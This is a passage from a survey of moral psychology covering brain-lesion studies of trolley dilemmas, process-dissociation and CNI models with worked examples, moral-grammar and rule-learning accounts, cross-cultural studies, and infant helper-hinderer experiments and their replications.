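Koenigs and colleagues suggest that patients who don't react emotionally to harm fall back on explicit rules. The rules forbid abandoning a baby for one's own convenience, and nothing favours it. In the harder cases, a rule against killing conflicts with the idea that it is better for more people to live, and the patients have no strong feeling to settle the matter. Nichols similarly proposes that rules and emotions both contribute to judgements about harm. Other evidence fits too. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people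 whose skin conductance rises more during such dilemmas are less likely to approve of harm, while patients with this damage show no such rise before they approve.

Yet the damage does more than remove an aversion. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, an angry response that leaves them poorer. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple change in how emotional the patients are can't explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues reply that these patients feel little for others but lose their temper easily when provoked, and that the dilemmas are about strangers while the game is about their own money. This reply is fair, though they worked it out after seeing both results.

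*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that the patients also pay unusually little attention to intentions, judging accidents and failed attempts to do harm mainly by what actually happened. If so, they may approve of the push partly because they overlook what the pusher means to do to the stranger. Greene later changed his view of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and in 2014 he and Amitai Shenhav proposed that it combines the emotional response with the count of lives into an overall judgement. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, suggest that it regulates the emotion.

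The age at which the damage occurs also matters. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported in 2014 that people who had suffered ventromedial damage while growing up were more willing than others to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. Patients injured as adults reject such actions as firmly as anyone else. Damage before the age of 16 can also lead to severe antisocial behaviour that resists correction, according to *The neurobiology of moral sense*.

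A likely explanation is that someone injured at 50 has already learned that selfish harm is wrong and can go on applying the rule without much feeling, while a child with the same injury may never learn it properly. That would fit the view that emotional reactions to harm both teach people moral rules, as Blair thinks, and affect their judgements at the time.

### Damage to the amygdala

Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022) found, in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, that people with this damage were less willing than others to sacrifice one person to save five. Blair's model would suggest the opposite. In that model, a child learns to link hurting people with their distress in the amygdala, so damage there would be expected to weaken the aversion to harming.

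They studied five South Africans with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder that had left calcium deposits in the basolateral amygdala on both sides of the brain but spared the rest of the amygdala. The comparison group was eleven healthy people from the same area with similar IQ, income and religion. The researchers translated Koenigs's 50 scenarios into Afrikaans, and a local assistant who spoke the participants' dialect helped with the testing.

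All 11 healthy people would flip the switch to save five people, but none of the five patients would. Across the 15 scenarios that involved sacrificing somebody, the patients approved 61 percentage points less often, and the most willing patient approved less often than the least willing healthy person. When a test would kill one person but lead to a vaccine for millions, ten of the healthy people approved and none of the patients did. The patients did not differ from the healthy people on the remaining moral scenarios, so they were not inclined to say no to everything.

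Van Honk and colleagues explain this with research on rodents. In rats, the basolateral amygdala supports choices based on expected outcomes, and the neighbouring central-medial amygdala supports choices based on habit. They conclude that the patients could no longer value an act by its expected outcome (model-based valuation) and had only its learned value to guide them.

Interviews afterwards complicate this conclusion. All five patients understood what would happen to the people on the tracks, but four said they could not sacrifice the one because it "hurts too much". Perhaps they could weigh the outcomes but felt an unusually strong aversion to harming someone. The rodent research allows for this, since the basolateral part normally restrains the central-medial part.

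Details of this kind are hard to settle with only five patients, but the difference in their answers is too large to dismiss. Van Honk and colleagues also speculated that the patients do not routinely distinguish between themselves and others, because the patients had been unusually generous to strangers in earlier work. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, found that the generosity of people with this damage falls faster than other people's as the recipient becomes more socially distant. This finding fits the speculation poorly.

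Damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes, can have a similar effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with such damage were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save several, and that their skin conductance showed more emotional arousal. Other studies of hippocampal patients have found no change, or more utilitarian answers from a few patients.

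### Same answer, different reasons

The uncertainty about whether the amygdala patients reasoned less or felt more is an example of a general problem. Someone may refuse to push because her aversion is strong or because her concern for the five is weak, and a researcher can't tell which from her answer. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, add that in the usual dilemmas the utilitarian answer is to act and the deontological answer is to do nothing. Suppose Ben would flip the switch whether it saved five people or only one. A researcher who gave him only the standard switch case would call his answer utilitarian, even though he just likes to act and the number of lives doesn't matter to him.

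In 2013 Paul Conway and Gawronski borrowed a method called process dissociation from research on memory to deal with the first difficulty. It adds dilemmas in which the harm would do too little good to be worthwhile, such as killing a stranger to save somebody from a broken leg. Let U be the probability that a person answers by asking what does the most good overall. Let D be the probability that she rejects the harm when U has not already settled the matter. If neither settles it, she accepts the harm. Then:

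- refusals when the harm does more good = (1 − U) × D
- refusals when the harm does less good = U + (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the first line from the second gives U, and dividing the first line by (1 − U) gives D. Suppose Anna refuses 40% of the time when the harm would do more good and 90% of the time when it would not. Her U is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her D is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Carl also refuses 40% of the time when the harm would do more good, but only 60% of the time when it would not. His U is 0.2 and his D is 0.5. Anna and Carl would look identical on ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, although Anna cares more than Carl about both the greater good and not harming anyone.

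The first results supported Greene's account. Conway and Gawronski found that a distracting task lowered U, the measure of utilitarian inclination, but not D, the measure of deontological inclination. They also found that people with more empathic concern had a higher D and that people who enjoy thinking hard had a higher U.

But refusing always means doing nothing in these dilemmas, so somebody who prefers to do nothing will get a high D. In 2017 Gawronski and four colleagues introduced the CNI model, which separately measures sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). The model needs some dilemmas in which a norm forbids an act and others in which a norm requires one, as when a doctor ought to treat a patient. In both kinds, the act sometimes does more good than harm and sometimes more harm than good.

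The model works through the three influences in order. With probability C, a person does whatever has the better consequences. If consequences don't decide it, she follows the norm with probability N. If the norm doesn't decide it either, she does nothing with probability I and otherwise acts. The chance of acting by this last route, which we can call R, is (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I). If C is 0.3, N is 0.4 and I is 0.6, R is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 0.17. The probability of acting in each kind of dilemma is then:

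| The norm | Consequences of acting | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbids the act | more good than harm | C + R | 0.47 |
| forbids the act | more harm than good | R | 0.17 |
| requires the act | more good than harm | C + (1 − C) × N + R | 0.75 |
| requires the act | more harm than good | (1 − C) × N + R | 0.45 |

Researchers work backwards from people's answers to find C, N and I. C is the difference between the first two rows, 0.3. N is the difference between the fourth row and the second, 0.28, divided by 1 − C, which gives 0.4. They can then calculate I from R. Real answers are noisier, so researchers use a computer to find the values that best fit all four rows.

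Suppose that distraction raises I from 0.6 to 0.8 and changes nothing else. R falls to about 0.08, and the probability of acting in the first row, the ordinary sacrificial dilemma, falls from 47% to 38%. A researcher who saw only that row might conclude that distraction had weakened people's reasoning about consequences. According to Dale and Gawronski, distracted people in two of the 2017 experiments approved of the sacrifice less often because they had a stronger preference for doing nothing, while C stayed the same. In two others, involving people more personally in the act also raised I but lowered N, although an emotional reaction against harm should have raised N.

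Greene's defenders can say that a preference for inaction is what he was trying to explain. Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin argued in 2020 that a bias against acting accounts for deontological judgements and doesn't compete with them. On that view, personal involvement raises I by strengthening the emotion, and distraction raises it by making the emotion harder to suppress. Dale and Gawronski reply that this is contradicted by another result, in which cheering people up, which supposedly dulls their reaction to harm, lowered N but did not change I.

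There is also reason to doubt that the parameter I measures an aversion to harming. A person with a high I is as reluctant to treat a patient as to push a stranger, and people do not usually recoil from treating a patient.

Research on reflection using the CNI model also goes against Greene's theory. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Some participants had to think about reasons for their answers, and others had to rely on their intuitions. Those who thought about reasons were more sensitive to moral norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one. Thinking about intuitions instead of reasons did not increase sensitivity to norms. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about, so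 some may have chosen a familiar rule because it is easy to defend, as Haidt would expect. Even so, their deontological judgements came with deliberate thought.

### Sacrificing one and caring about everyone

Even people with a high U might not be utilitarians. Utilitarians hold that everyone's well-being counts equally, so they think people should sometimes sacrifice one person to save five, and should also give up a lot to help distant strangers. In 2015 the philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues tested whether these two attitudes go together. People who approved more of sacrificing one person to save several identified less with humanity as a whole, gave less to charity and were more tolerant of unethical conduct in business. In two further studies, approving of such killings was unrelated to thinking that people should help the distant poor or make sacrifices of their own.

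Kahane's results fit the small link that Marshall and colleagues found between psychopathy and approval of sacrifice. *Cold or calculating?* (2013), a brain-imaging study, found evidence of two routes to this approval. Approval was associated with both psychoticism, a trait that involves little concern for others, and a liking for effortful thought. Only psychoticism was associated with lower activity during these judgements in a brain region involved in guilt and empathic concern.

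Conway, Greene and two colleagues replied in 2018 using process dissociation. They found that antisocial traits were associated with a lower D but not a higher U, so callous people resembled utilitarians only because they minded the harm less. They also found that professional philosophers who favour utilitarian theories were more willing than other philosophers to approve of sacrifices. Both sides accept that approval of pushing the stranger can come from indifference, but they disagree about how often a concern for the greater good also lies behind it.

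### One process or two

Quinlan and Cohen think researchers shouldn't infer how people reasoned from the answers they give at all. To call a yes utilitarian and a no deontological, they argue, researchers have to assume that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always favours the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. If half of a group approves of flipping the switch, half may have used each kind of reasoning, but it's also possible that everyone tried to do the most good and half got it wrong, or that everyone guessed. If researchers need a theory to label the answers, the labelled answers can't support that theory. Quinlan and Cohen say process dissociation and the CNI model have the same weakness, because both assume that anyone who reasons about consequences always reaches the answer the researchers chose in advance.

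Quinlan and Cohen's alternative is psychological value theory, which Cohen helped to develop. It holds that people put a value on each option, such as the five lives and the one. These values are slightly uncertain, so people collect impressions of them until one option is clearly ahead. They decide quickly and consistently when the values are far apart, but slowly and sometimes inconsistently when the values are close. They may also start out leaning towards one answer. On this theory, people refuse to push because they lean more strongly towards doing nothing when acting means laying hands on someone. Quinlan and Cohen say the model accounts for over 90% of the variation in people's choices and response times.

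They apply it to a 2018 experiment by Dries Bostyn and colleagues. Participants sat in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one, and believed that the five would soon get a painful but harmless shock unless they pressed a button to send it to the one. Only 16% let the five be shocked, compared with 34% of people who answered a written version. Scores on earlier questionnaires about sacrificial dilemmas did not predict who would press the button. Bostyn and colleagues described letting the five be shocked as deontological and pressing the button as consequentialist. Quinlan and Cohen argue that real mice may simply have changed how strongly people leaned towards pressing.

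Their complaint about labels applies to much of the research, but less to the results from patients. Koenigs's findings can be described without labels. People with ventromedial damage approved more often of smothering the baby but no more often of flipping the switch, and any theory has to explain that. Saying that pushing makes people lean towards inaction doesn't explain why pushing does this more than flipping a switch does. An aversion to attacking people would explain it, and psychological value theory could include one.

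Quinlan and Cohen also call the dual-process theory unfalsifiable, and ask which results all of its supporters would accept as refuting it. This criticism is too strong for the original version. Greene predicted a particular pattern of response times, and he dropped that claim after McGuire and colleagues showed that the pattern came from a few easy dilemmas. A fairer criticism is that he then based the theory on other evidence, and that supporters can dismiss almost any failed experiment by saying it didn't arouse enough emotion.

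Bammel (2024), in *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, argues that Greene's original theory needs a mind with separate parts that work independently. If the brain is one connected system, emotion and reasoning may still differ in how much they contribute to a judgement, but neither is tied to just one answer. This more modest version of the theory is harder to attack but predicts less, because it allows for both the quick utilitarian answers that Bago and De Neys recorded and people who think hard and then refuse to push.

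## The rules that moral intuitions seem to follow, and whether they are inborn

If people refuse to push the stranger because they dislike attacking people, we need to know what they count as an attack, since flipping the switch also sends a boxcar into someone who hasn't agreed to it. The legal scholar John Mikhail and the psychologist Marc Hauser think that people sort such acts by rules that nobody taught them and most can't state. They compare these rules to grammar. English speakers know that "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" doesn't, but few could explain why.

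### A grammar of acts

Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) claim that all humans have a moral faculty, which they use to judge acts by their causes and consequences. The paper takes its logic from Chomsky's work on language. In Hauser's version, people have to analyse an act before they can react to it, so the horror at pushing someone may follow the judgement instead of producing it. In Greene's dual-process account, the horror comes first and produces the judgement.

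Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, treats ordinary people as intuitive lawyers. The boxcar stories don't mention means, side effects or consent, so people must work these out for themselves. On his account they do it in roughly five steps:

1. They put the events in order. In the switch case, a bystander flips the switch, the boxcar turns, and it hits a workman on the side track. In the footbridge case, he pushes the stranger, the stranger falls, and the boxcar hits him and stops.
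2. They work out who caused what. In both cases the bystander caused the boxcar to hit someone.
3. They mark each outcome as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing one is good.
4. They assume that the bystander is aiming at the good outcome. Whatever he has to bring about to reach it is a means, and anything else he causes is a side effect.
5. They check whether he has done anything of a forbidden type, such as battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent.

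A quick way to do the fourth step is to imagine that the victim isn't there. If the workman weren't on the side track, flipping the switch would still save the five, so hitting him is a side effect. If the stranger weren't on the bridge, the bystander would have nothing to stop the boxcar with, so hitting him is a means of saving the five.

Both acts cause a battery, so a rule against battery would forbid both. But Mikhail thinks people also apply the principle of double effect, which theologians and lawyers have long used. It allows an otherwise forbidden act if the person does not intend the forbidden part, the good effects outweigh the bad, and there is no better alternative. The principle allows flipping the switch but forbids pushing, however many people it would save, because the bystander who pushes intends the battery as a means of saving them.

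The loop case, devised by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, is a better test because nobody gets pushed. The side track curves back and rejoins the main track ahead of the five, so the boxcar would still kill them if it didn't hit the workman and stop. Hitting him is now a means of saving them. In a variant, a heavy weight behind him would stop the boxcar anyway, so hitting him is a side effect again. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put these cases to several thousand visitors to a website. About 56% said the bystander could turn the boxcar in the loop case, and about 72% said so in the variant. The principle predicts this difference, though if moral intuitions followed a grammar, we would expect a clearer verdict than 56%.

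Mikhail can reply, as Chomsky does about language, that what people know differs from how they perform on a given day, so a speaker's slip doesn't refute a grammar. But about half of Awad's website visitors would have pushed the stranger, which is a large share to explain as slips.

Hauser left Harvard in 2011 after the university found him responsible for scientific misconduct. The US government's findings were about his experiments on monkeys, and other researchers have since replicated the main results on moral dilemmas.

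### Which rules people can state

People who follow a rule they can't state should judge in line with it and then struggle to explain their judgements. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles in this way:

- Harm that someone causes by acting is worse than harm that he allows by doing nothing.
- Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect.
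- Harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it.

They wrote 18 pairs of stories, and the two stories in each pair differed in only one of these respects. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a boxcar. In the stories paired with it, Jeff fails to pull a lever that would stop the man from falling, Frank pushes the man, and Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar and, as a side effect, drops a man in its new path. The 332 visitors who finished rated each act from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory).

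In 17 of the 18 pairs, the ratings differed significantly in the predicted direction, though often by small amounts. In the boxcar stories, participants rated pushing 1.07 points lower than pulling the lever, acting 0.70 lower than doing nothing, and using the man as a means 0.50 lower than killing him as a side effect.

The researchers then showed people pairs of their own answers and asked them to explain why the answers differed. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it identified a real difference between the stories that could account for the different answers.

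| Principle | Sufficient explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action and omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact and no contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Means and side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

Most people could give the rule about acting and doing nothing, but most could not give the rule about means. Some made up explanations, saying that they had clicked the wrong button or that the victim might survive when the story ruled that out. They did this about three times as often for the rule about means as for the rule about acting. People could often see that contact had affected their judgment, but they didn't want to defend it. One wrote, "that view is hard to justify now".

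The test has a limit, because someone who can state a rule afterwards may not have used it at the time. In *The Philosopher in the Theater*, Cushman and Greene describe a brain-imaging study that checked whether people apply the action principle as they judge. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which people use when they apply abstract rules, was more active when they judged harmful omissions than when they judged harmful acts. If they had been applying a rule that excuses omissions, this activity should have been greatest in the people who excused omissions most, but it was greatest in those who condemned them most. It seems to take effort to judge letting someone die as harshly as killing him, but no effort to judge it less harshly.

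People who state a moral principle may have adopted it after making the judgements it seems to explain. Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave dilemmas to about 280 people with graduate degrees in philosophy. Those who saw a switch-type case before a push-type case were about 30% more likely to endorse the principle of double effect at the end than those who saw them in the reverse order. The effect was as strong among ethics specialists with doctorates.

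### Muscle and intention

Pushing someone involves touching him, standing near him and using one's own strength on him. The 2006 study didn't separate these, but Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) did in *Pushing Moral Buttons*. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each person one of four footbridge stories. In these, the bystander pushes the man with his hands, pushes him with a pole, drops him through a trapdoor using a switch next to the man, or does so using a switch far away.

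Neither distance nor touch made a significant difference, but using the trapdoor was significantly more acceptable than using the pole. In his 2013 book *Moral Tribes*, Greene reports that 31% approved of pushing the victim by hand, 33% of pushing him with a pole, 59% of opening the trapdoor with a nearby switch, and 63% of opening it with a distant one. The researchers concluded that what matters is personal force, meaning that the force which strikes the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. Firing a gun doesn't count, because the explosion propels the bullet.

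They found the same with a different story, in which a speedboat can reach five drowning people only by losing a passenger who can't swim. Shoving him out by hand was rated 2.28 out of 7 and shoving him out with an oar 2.33, while accelerating so that he fell off the back was rated 3.3.

Personal force turned out to matter only in combination with intention. Greene and his colleagues sorted 19 stories from the 2006 study by both factors and averaged the ratings:

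| | Personal force | No personal force |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| Harm is a side effect | 4.53 | 4.25 |

Force lowered the rating by 0.66 points when the harm was a means. When the harm was a side effect, the rating was slightly higher with force, but the difference was not significant. Changing the harm from a side effect to a means lowered the rating by 0.67 points without force and by 1.61 points with it.

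A new experiment with 366 people gave a starker result. In one story, a bystander has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and will knock a man off as he passes. In another, the bystander has to push the man out of the way to get there. People judged the push significantly worse than the collision. They judged the collision, the loop case and the loop case with the weight about equally acceptable.

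The last of these comparisons is a problem for Mikhail, because his rule depends on the difference between the two loop cases. Greene and colleagues attribute the difference earlier studies found to their wording, which described the victim as "a heavy object" in the loop case only. Their own sample was large enough that they would very probably have detected even a small effect. The push on the narrow bridge is less of a problem for Mikhail. The man's death does nothing to save the five, but the shove is a battery, and the bystander uses it to get past.

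Greene and his colleagues suggest that when people consider an act, something in the brain checks the planned movement and rejects it if the plan is to harm someone with muscular force. That would fit the mock attacks in *Simulating Murder*, where people reacted to a familiar violent movement though they knew it was harmless. It would also make the rule much less like law, since no legal code treats pushing someone to their death with a pole as worse than dropping them through a trapdoor.

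Greene (2016) accepts in *Solving the Trolley Problem* that the theory does not cover every case. It can't explain why people approve of the loop case more than the trapdoor case, since in both the victim is used as a means and nobody uses force on him. Railton (2017), a philosopher, informally polled his students about a case in which a bystander beckons to a man so that he steps in front of the trolley. Most objected, though beckoning takes no force. Railton thinks that people have learned to model what others are like, and that they recoil from the sort of person who would trick a trusting man to his death. Informal polls of students are weak evidence for that explanation, but they do show that force isn't the only thing people object to.

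### The same dilemmas elsewhere

Nearly all of these people were English-speaking, but a universal grammar should hold for everyone. Awad and colleagues collected answers from website visitors in 42 countries, who also judged the loop case. On average, 72% would turn the boxcar, fewer than would flip the ordinary switch but more than would push. The order of the three cases was the same in every country.

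The gap between the switch and the loop, which differ only in whether the victim is used as a means, was small and much the same in every country with enough respondents. The gap between the loop and the footbridge, which adds pushing, was twice as large and varied a good deal between countries. So the effect that looks most like Mikhail's rule is more uniform across countries, but it accounts for less of how people respond.

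*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2009 experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, grouped into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Personal force made harm less acceptable in all three clusters. The combined effect of force and intention appeared again in the Western cluster, but the evidence was inconclusive in the other two because the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded. The researchers found no strong link between a country's individualism and how its participants answered.

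Awad and his colleagues take the common ordering as a sign of basic cognitive processes. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a 2025 paper, objects that they offer no evidence for this inference. Websites and university panels also reach people who share influences such as films, schooling and criminal codes that punish deliberate killing most severely.

Small-scale societies, where people live by farming, herding or foraging among neighbours they know well, make a better test. The little evidence from them on sacrificial dilemmas conflicts. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports that horticulturalists in Nicaragua readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, indigenous people in the remote Yalimo valley of Papua accepted such a sacrifice less often than Canadians did.

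In 2016 the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett and his colleagues published a study of 322 people in eight small-scale societies and two Western communities. Participants heard stories in which someone did harm, such as taking another person's bag or poisoning a water supply, either on purpose or by mistake. People in every society gave some weight to the reasons for an act, but the amount varied widely. People in the Western communities treated a mistake as a strong excuse, while Fijian villagers on Yasawa and some other groups judged the act almost as bad either way.

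Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, doubt that some people don't think about intentions. In Madagascar they found that people expect incest to bring catastrophe even when the couple didn't know they were related, and believe the whole community must help to repair the damage. Yet the same people distinguish deliberate from accidental wrongs elsewhere, and can do so for incest too. Their concern with incest is something other than blame. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere sometimes judge only by what happened, so a society could extend that habit to most wrongs without its members lacking any mental capacity.

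These studies compared deliberate harm with accidents, whereas the principle of double effect compares two kinds of harm that the agent foresees. Someone could ignore whether a harm was accidental and still care whether it was used as a means. But if intention had a fixed place in an inborn moral grammar, it would be odd for it to count for so little on Yasawa. The defenders' best answer again comes from linguistics. Chomsky thought that children inherit a set of options, such as whether the verb comes before or after its object, and that the language they hear determines which options they use. Hauser suggested that moral rules might vary in the same way. The theory then fits the variation, but it also rules out fewer possible findings, and nobody has drawn up an agreed list of the moral options.

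### Whether children could learn the rules

Mikhail's main argument for an inborn grammar is the poverty of the stimulus. Judging by double effect means keeping track of ends, means, side effects and battery. Parents say "don't hit your sister" and "say sorry", but they don't explain that a foreseen harm is more excusable than an intended one. Most probably couldn't, since only a third of the explanations in the 2006 study accounted for that difference. Mikhail concludes that children can't have learned the rule from their parents.

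The philosopher Chandra Sripada replied that children have only simple commands to learn. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus*, Mikhail answers that even young children's judgements are closer to a legal code, with theories of crime, contract and agency, than to a list of such commands. The dispute is then about how much small children know and how early they know it, and most of the evidence on this comes from infants and toddlers.

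But a learner can pick up a rule that nobody states. Shaun Nichols and four colleagues argued this in their 2016 paper *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. In their account, the learner compares the possible rules and looks for the one that makes the examples she has seen least surprising.

Suppose a child at nursery is trying to work out a rule about hurting others. A narrow rule would forbid hurting anyone yourself, and would cover four kinds of act: hitting, biting, kicking and pushing. A wide rule would also forbid letting anyone get hurt, and would cover eight more, such as leaving a gate open or not calling a teacher. She sees the teacher scold three children, one for hitting, one for biting and one for pushing.

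If the narrow rule is right and each kind of violation is equally likely to come up, each example has a 1/4 chance, so the chance of these three is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/64. If the wide rule is right, it is 1/12 × 1/12 × 1/12, or 1/1,728. The examples are 27 times as likely under the narrow rule. If she began with no preference, she should now be about 96% sure (27/28) that the narrow rule is right. Even if she had first thought the wide rule nine times as likely, the narrow rule would now be three times as likely as the wide one.

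The child infers that omissions are different without being told. If the rule also covered omissions, it would be quite a coincidence that all three scoldings were for things children did. A single scolding for leaving the gate open would rule out the narrow rule, which covers only actions.

The calculation assumes that the scoldings are a fair sample of violations. If the teacher enforces the wide rule but notices bites more readily than open gates, the child would see much the same scoldings whichever rule was in force, and the 27 to 1 ratio would shrink towards 1 to 1. A child who didn't allow for this would wrongly settle on the narrow rule.

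Nichols and his colleagues looked at recordings of parents talking to young children and found that nearly all the rebukes were for things the child had done, not things the child had let happen. They also taught adults made-up rules by example. After a single example of someone deliberately causing an outcome, people thought the rule forbade causing it but not allowing it.

In the nursery case, one example gives odds of only 3 to 1, so the adults probably already had a bias towards rules about acts. A nativist would call this bias inborn, but in 2017 Ayars and Nichols tested whether it could be learned. People who were first taught three rules that forbade allowing an outcome were more likely to read a new rule in the same way. In another experiment, people who had seen laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. So people seem to learn what rules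 are generally like as well as what each rule forbids. This could explain how children on Yasawa and in Los Angeles come to treat accidents so differently.

The participants in these experiments were adults who had been learning rules all their lives, so the results don't show how a three-year-old makes the same judgments. The experiments on doing and allowing harm also test a rule that people can usually state. The principle of double effect is harder to explain by learning, since parents rarely have occasion to scold a child for a harm that she foresaw but that wasn't a means to her goal.

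To consider the narrow rule, a child also has to be able to tell doing from allowing, and Mikhail could say that this ability is the inborn part. However, Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between acts and omissions and between means and side effects also affect how people think about events with no moral content. If John rolls a ball at some pins and Jane merely lets a ball roll into them, people say that John caused the pins to fall, and intended it, more than Jane did. If the pins were a child, John would seem worse than Jane. On this view, a general way of understanding actions shapes the moral rules, so there is no need for a separate moral grammar. The inborn part may be that understanding, together with whatever makes a child's injury matter more than a fallen pin.

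### What everyone would agree to

Neither the grammar account nor the statistical learning account explains why people sometimes set a rule aside. Nearly everyone knows not to jump a queue, but most people would let someone go to the front of the queue at a deli to ask for a spoon. Sydney Levine and colleagues, including Cushman, propose that people try to work out what everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain. Actual bargaining is usually too slow, so people approximate it by following a familiar rule that stands in for an agreement that has worked before, by imagining the bargain, or by asking what would happen if everybody did the same.

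In 2020 Levine and another group tested the last of these. In their story, a new kind of hook lets people catch more fish, but the lake's stock would collapse if many fishermen used it. People thought it less acceptable for one man to use the hook when many others wanted to than when few did, though his own catch did no harm in either version. Neither a fixed rule about hooks nor the consequences of his own action can explain the difference.

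The footbridge case is harder for this view to explain. Six people who didn't know which of them would be on the bridge should all agree to the push, because it would cut each one's chance of dying from five in six to one in six. Levine's account can explain why people refuse only by adding that they rely on the rule against shoving instead of imagining the bargain. That is plausible for an emergency, since a rule that let people seize each other whenever it saved more lives would be dangerous in ordinary life. But the theory must then predict when people will follow the rule and when they will imagine the bargain, or it could fit either answer.

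## What infants and toddlers show

Nichols taught his made-up rules to adults. To find out what people start with, psychologists have turned to infants, who can't yet follow a rule. The most famous experiments test whether babies prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones. The separate question of whether small children mind hurting somebody has been studied mostly by watching them cry, comfort others and hit.

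### The climber on the hill

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom, psychologists then at Yale, reported the best-known experiment in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and slide back. In some scenes another shape pushed the climber to the top, and in others a third shape pushed it down. Once the infants had lost interest in the scenes, an experimenter who didn't know which shape had done what offered them the two that had pushed the climber. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

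The researchers then paired each shape with a neutral one that had neither helped nor hindered. Infants chose the helper over the neutral shape and the neutral shape over the hinderer, so they seemed both to like helping and to dislike hindering. The researchers interpreted this fairly cautiously. In a passage that Goldman quotes in *origins of morality puppet show style*, they claimed that the infants' judgements had "one crucial component of genuine moral judgements", which is that the infants had no personal stake in what they judged.

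Hamlin (2013) went further in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, arguing for an "innate moral core" of abilities that emerge without teaching or particular experiences of helping and harming, and that shape later moral learning. Hamlin reasoned that unrelated people can cooperate as a group only if they care about one another, can recognise and dislike those who don't help, and are willing to punish them. If humans evolved to cooperate in this way, we might expect early signs of all three. Hamlin reported that 75% to 100% of infants preferred the helper in every one of the laboratory's studies, starting at about four and a half months, when babies can first reach for things. Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach, looked less at the hinderer than at a neutral shape, but no more at the helper than at a neutral one.

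By six months, a baby has already dropped many toys and had people pick them up or take them away. Woo, Tan and Hamlin (2022), in *Human Morality Is Based on an Early-Emerging Moral Core*, accept that infants might like seeing strangers help each other because they have enjoyed being helped themselves. They think three-month-olds provide stronger evidence because babies that young have had so little time to learn.

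### Trying it in other laboratories

The case depends on the preference being real, and other researchers have had trouble finding it. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, tested 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months using animated hill videos from Hamlin's laboratory. They sent Hamlin recordings of their pilot sessions and began the experiment only when Hamlin agreed that the procedure was close enough to the original. Sixteen infants chose the helper and 16 chose the hinderer.

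Using the same videos, Woo and Hamlin had found that 23 of 32 infants chose the helper. The gap of seven infants between the two results could still be chance, because each group had only 32 infants. Both results would be unsurprising if about 60% of infants in general chose the helper, which would be a real preference but a much weaker one than the 26 out of 28 in the original experiment.

A much larger study has since suggested that even 60% is too high for the hill experiment. Researchers in 37 laboratories on five continents, Hamlin among them, agreed on one procedure and registered it in advance. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) report testing 1,018 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, of whom 567 gave results they could use. Among those who saw a climber, 49.34% chose the helper. Other infants saw the same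 pushes applied to an object that never moved by itself, and 55.85% of them chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other.

If only half of the 567 infants had seen the climber, chance would seldom have moved the result more than six percentage points from the true figure. The result is therefore compatible with a slight preference, but not with one nearly as strong as the preference found in 2007. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier researchers thought, appears later, or doesn't exist. The study's main weakness is that 451 infants dropped out of the analysis, and those who remained may not have been typical.

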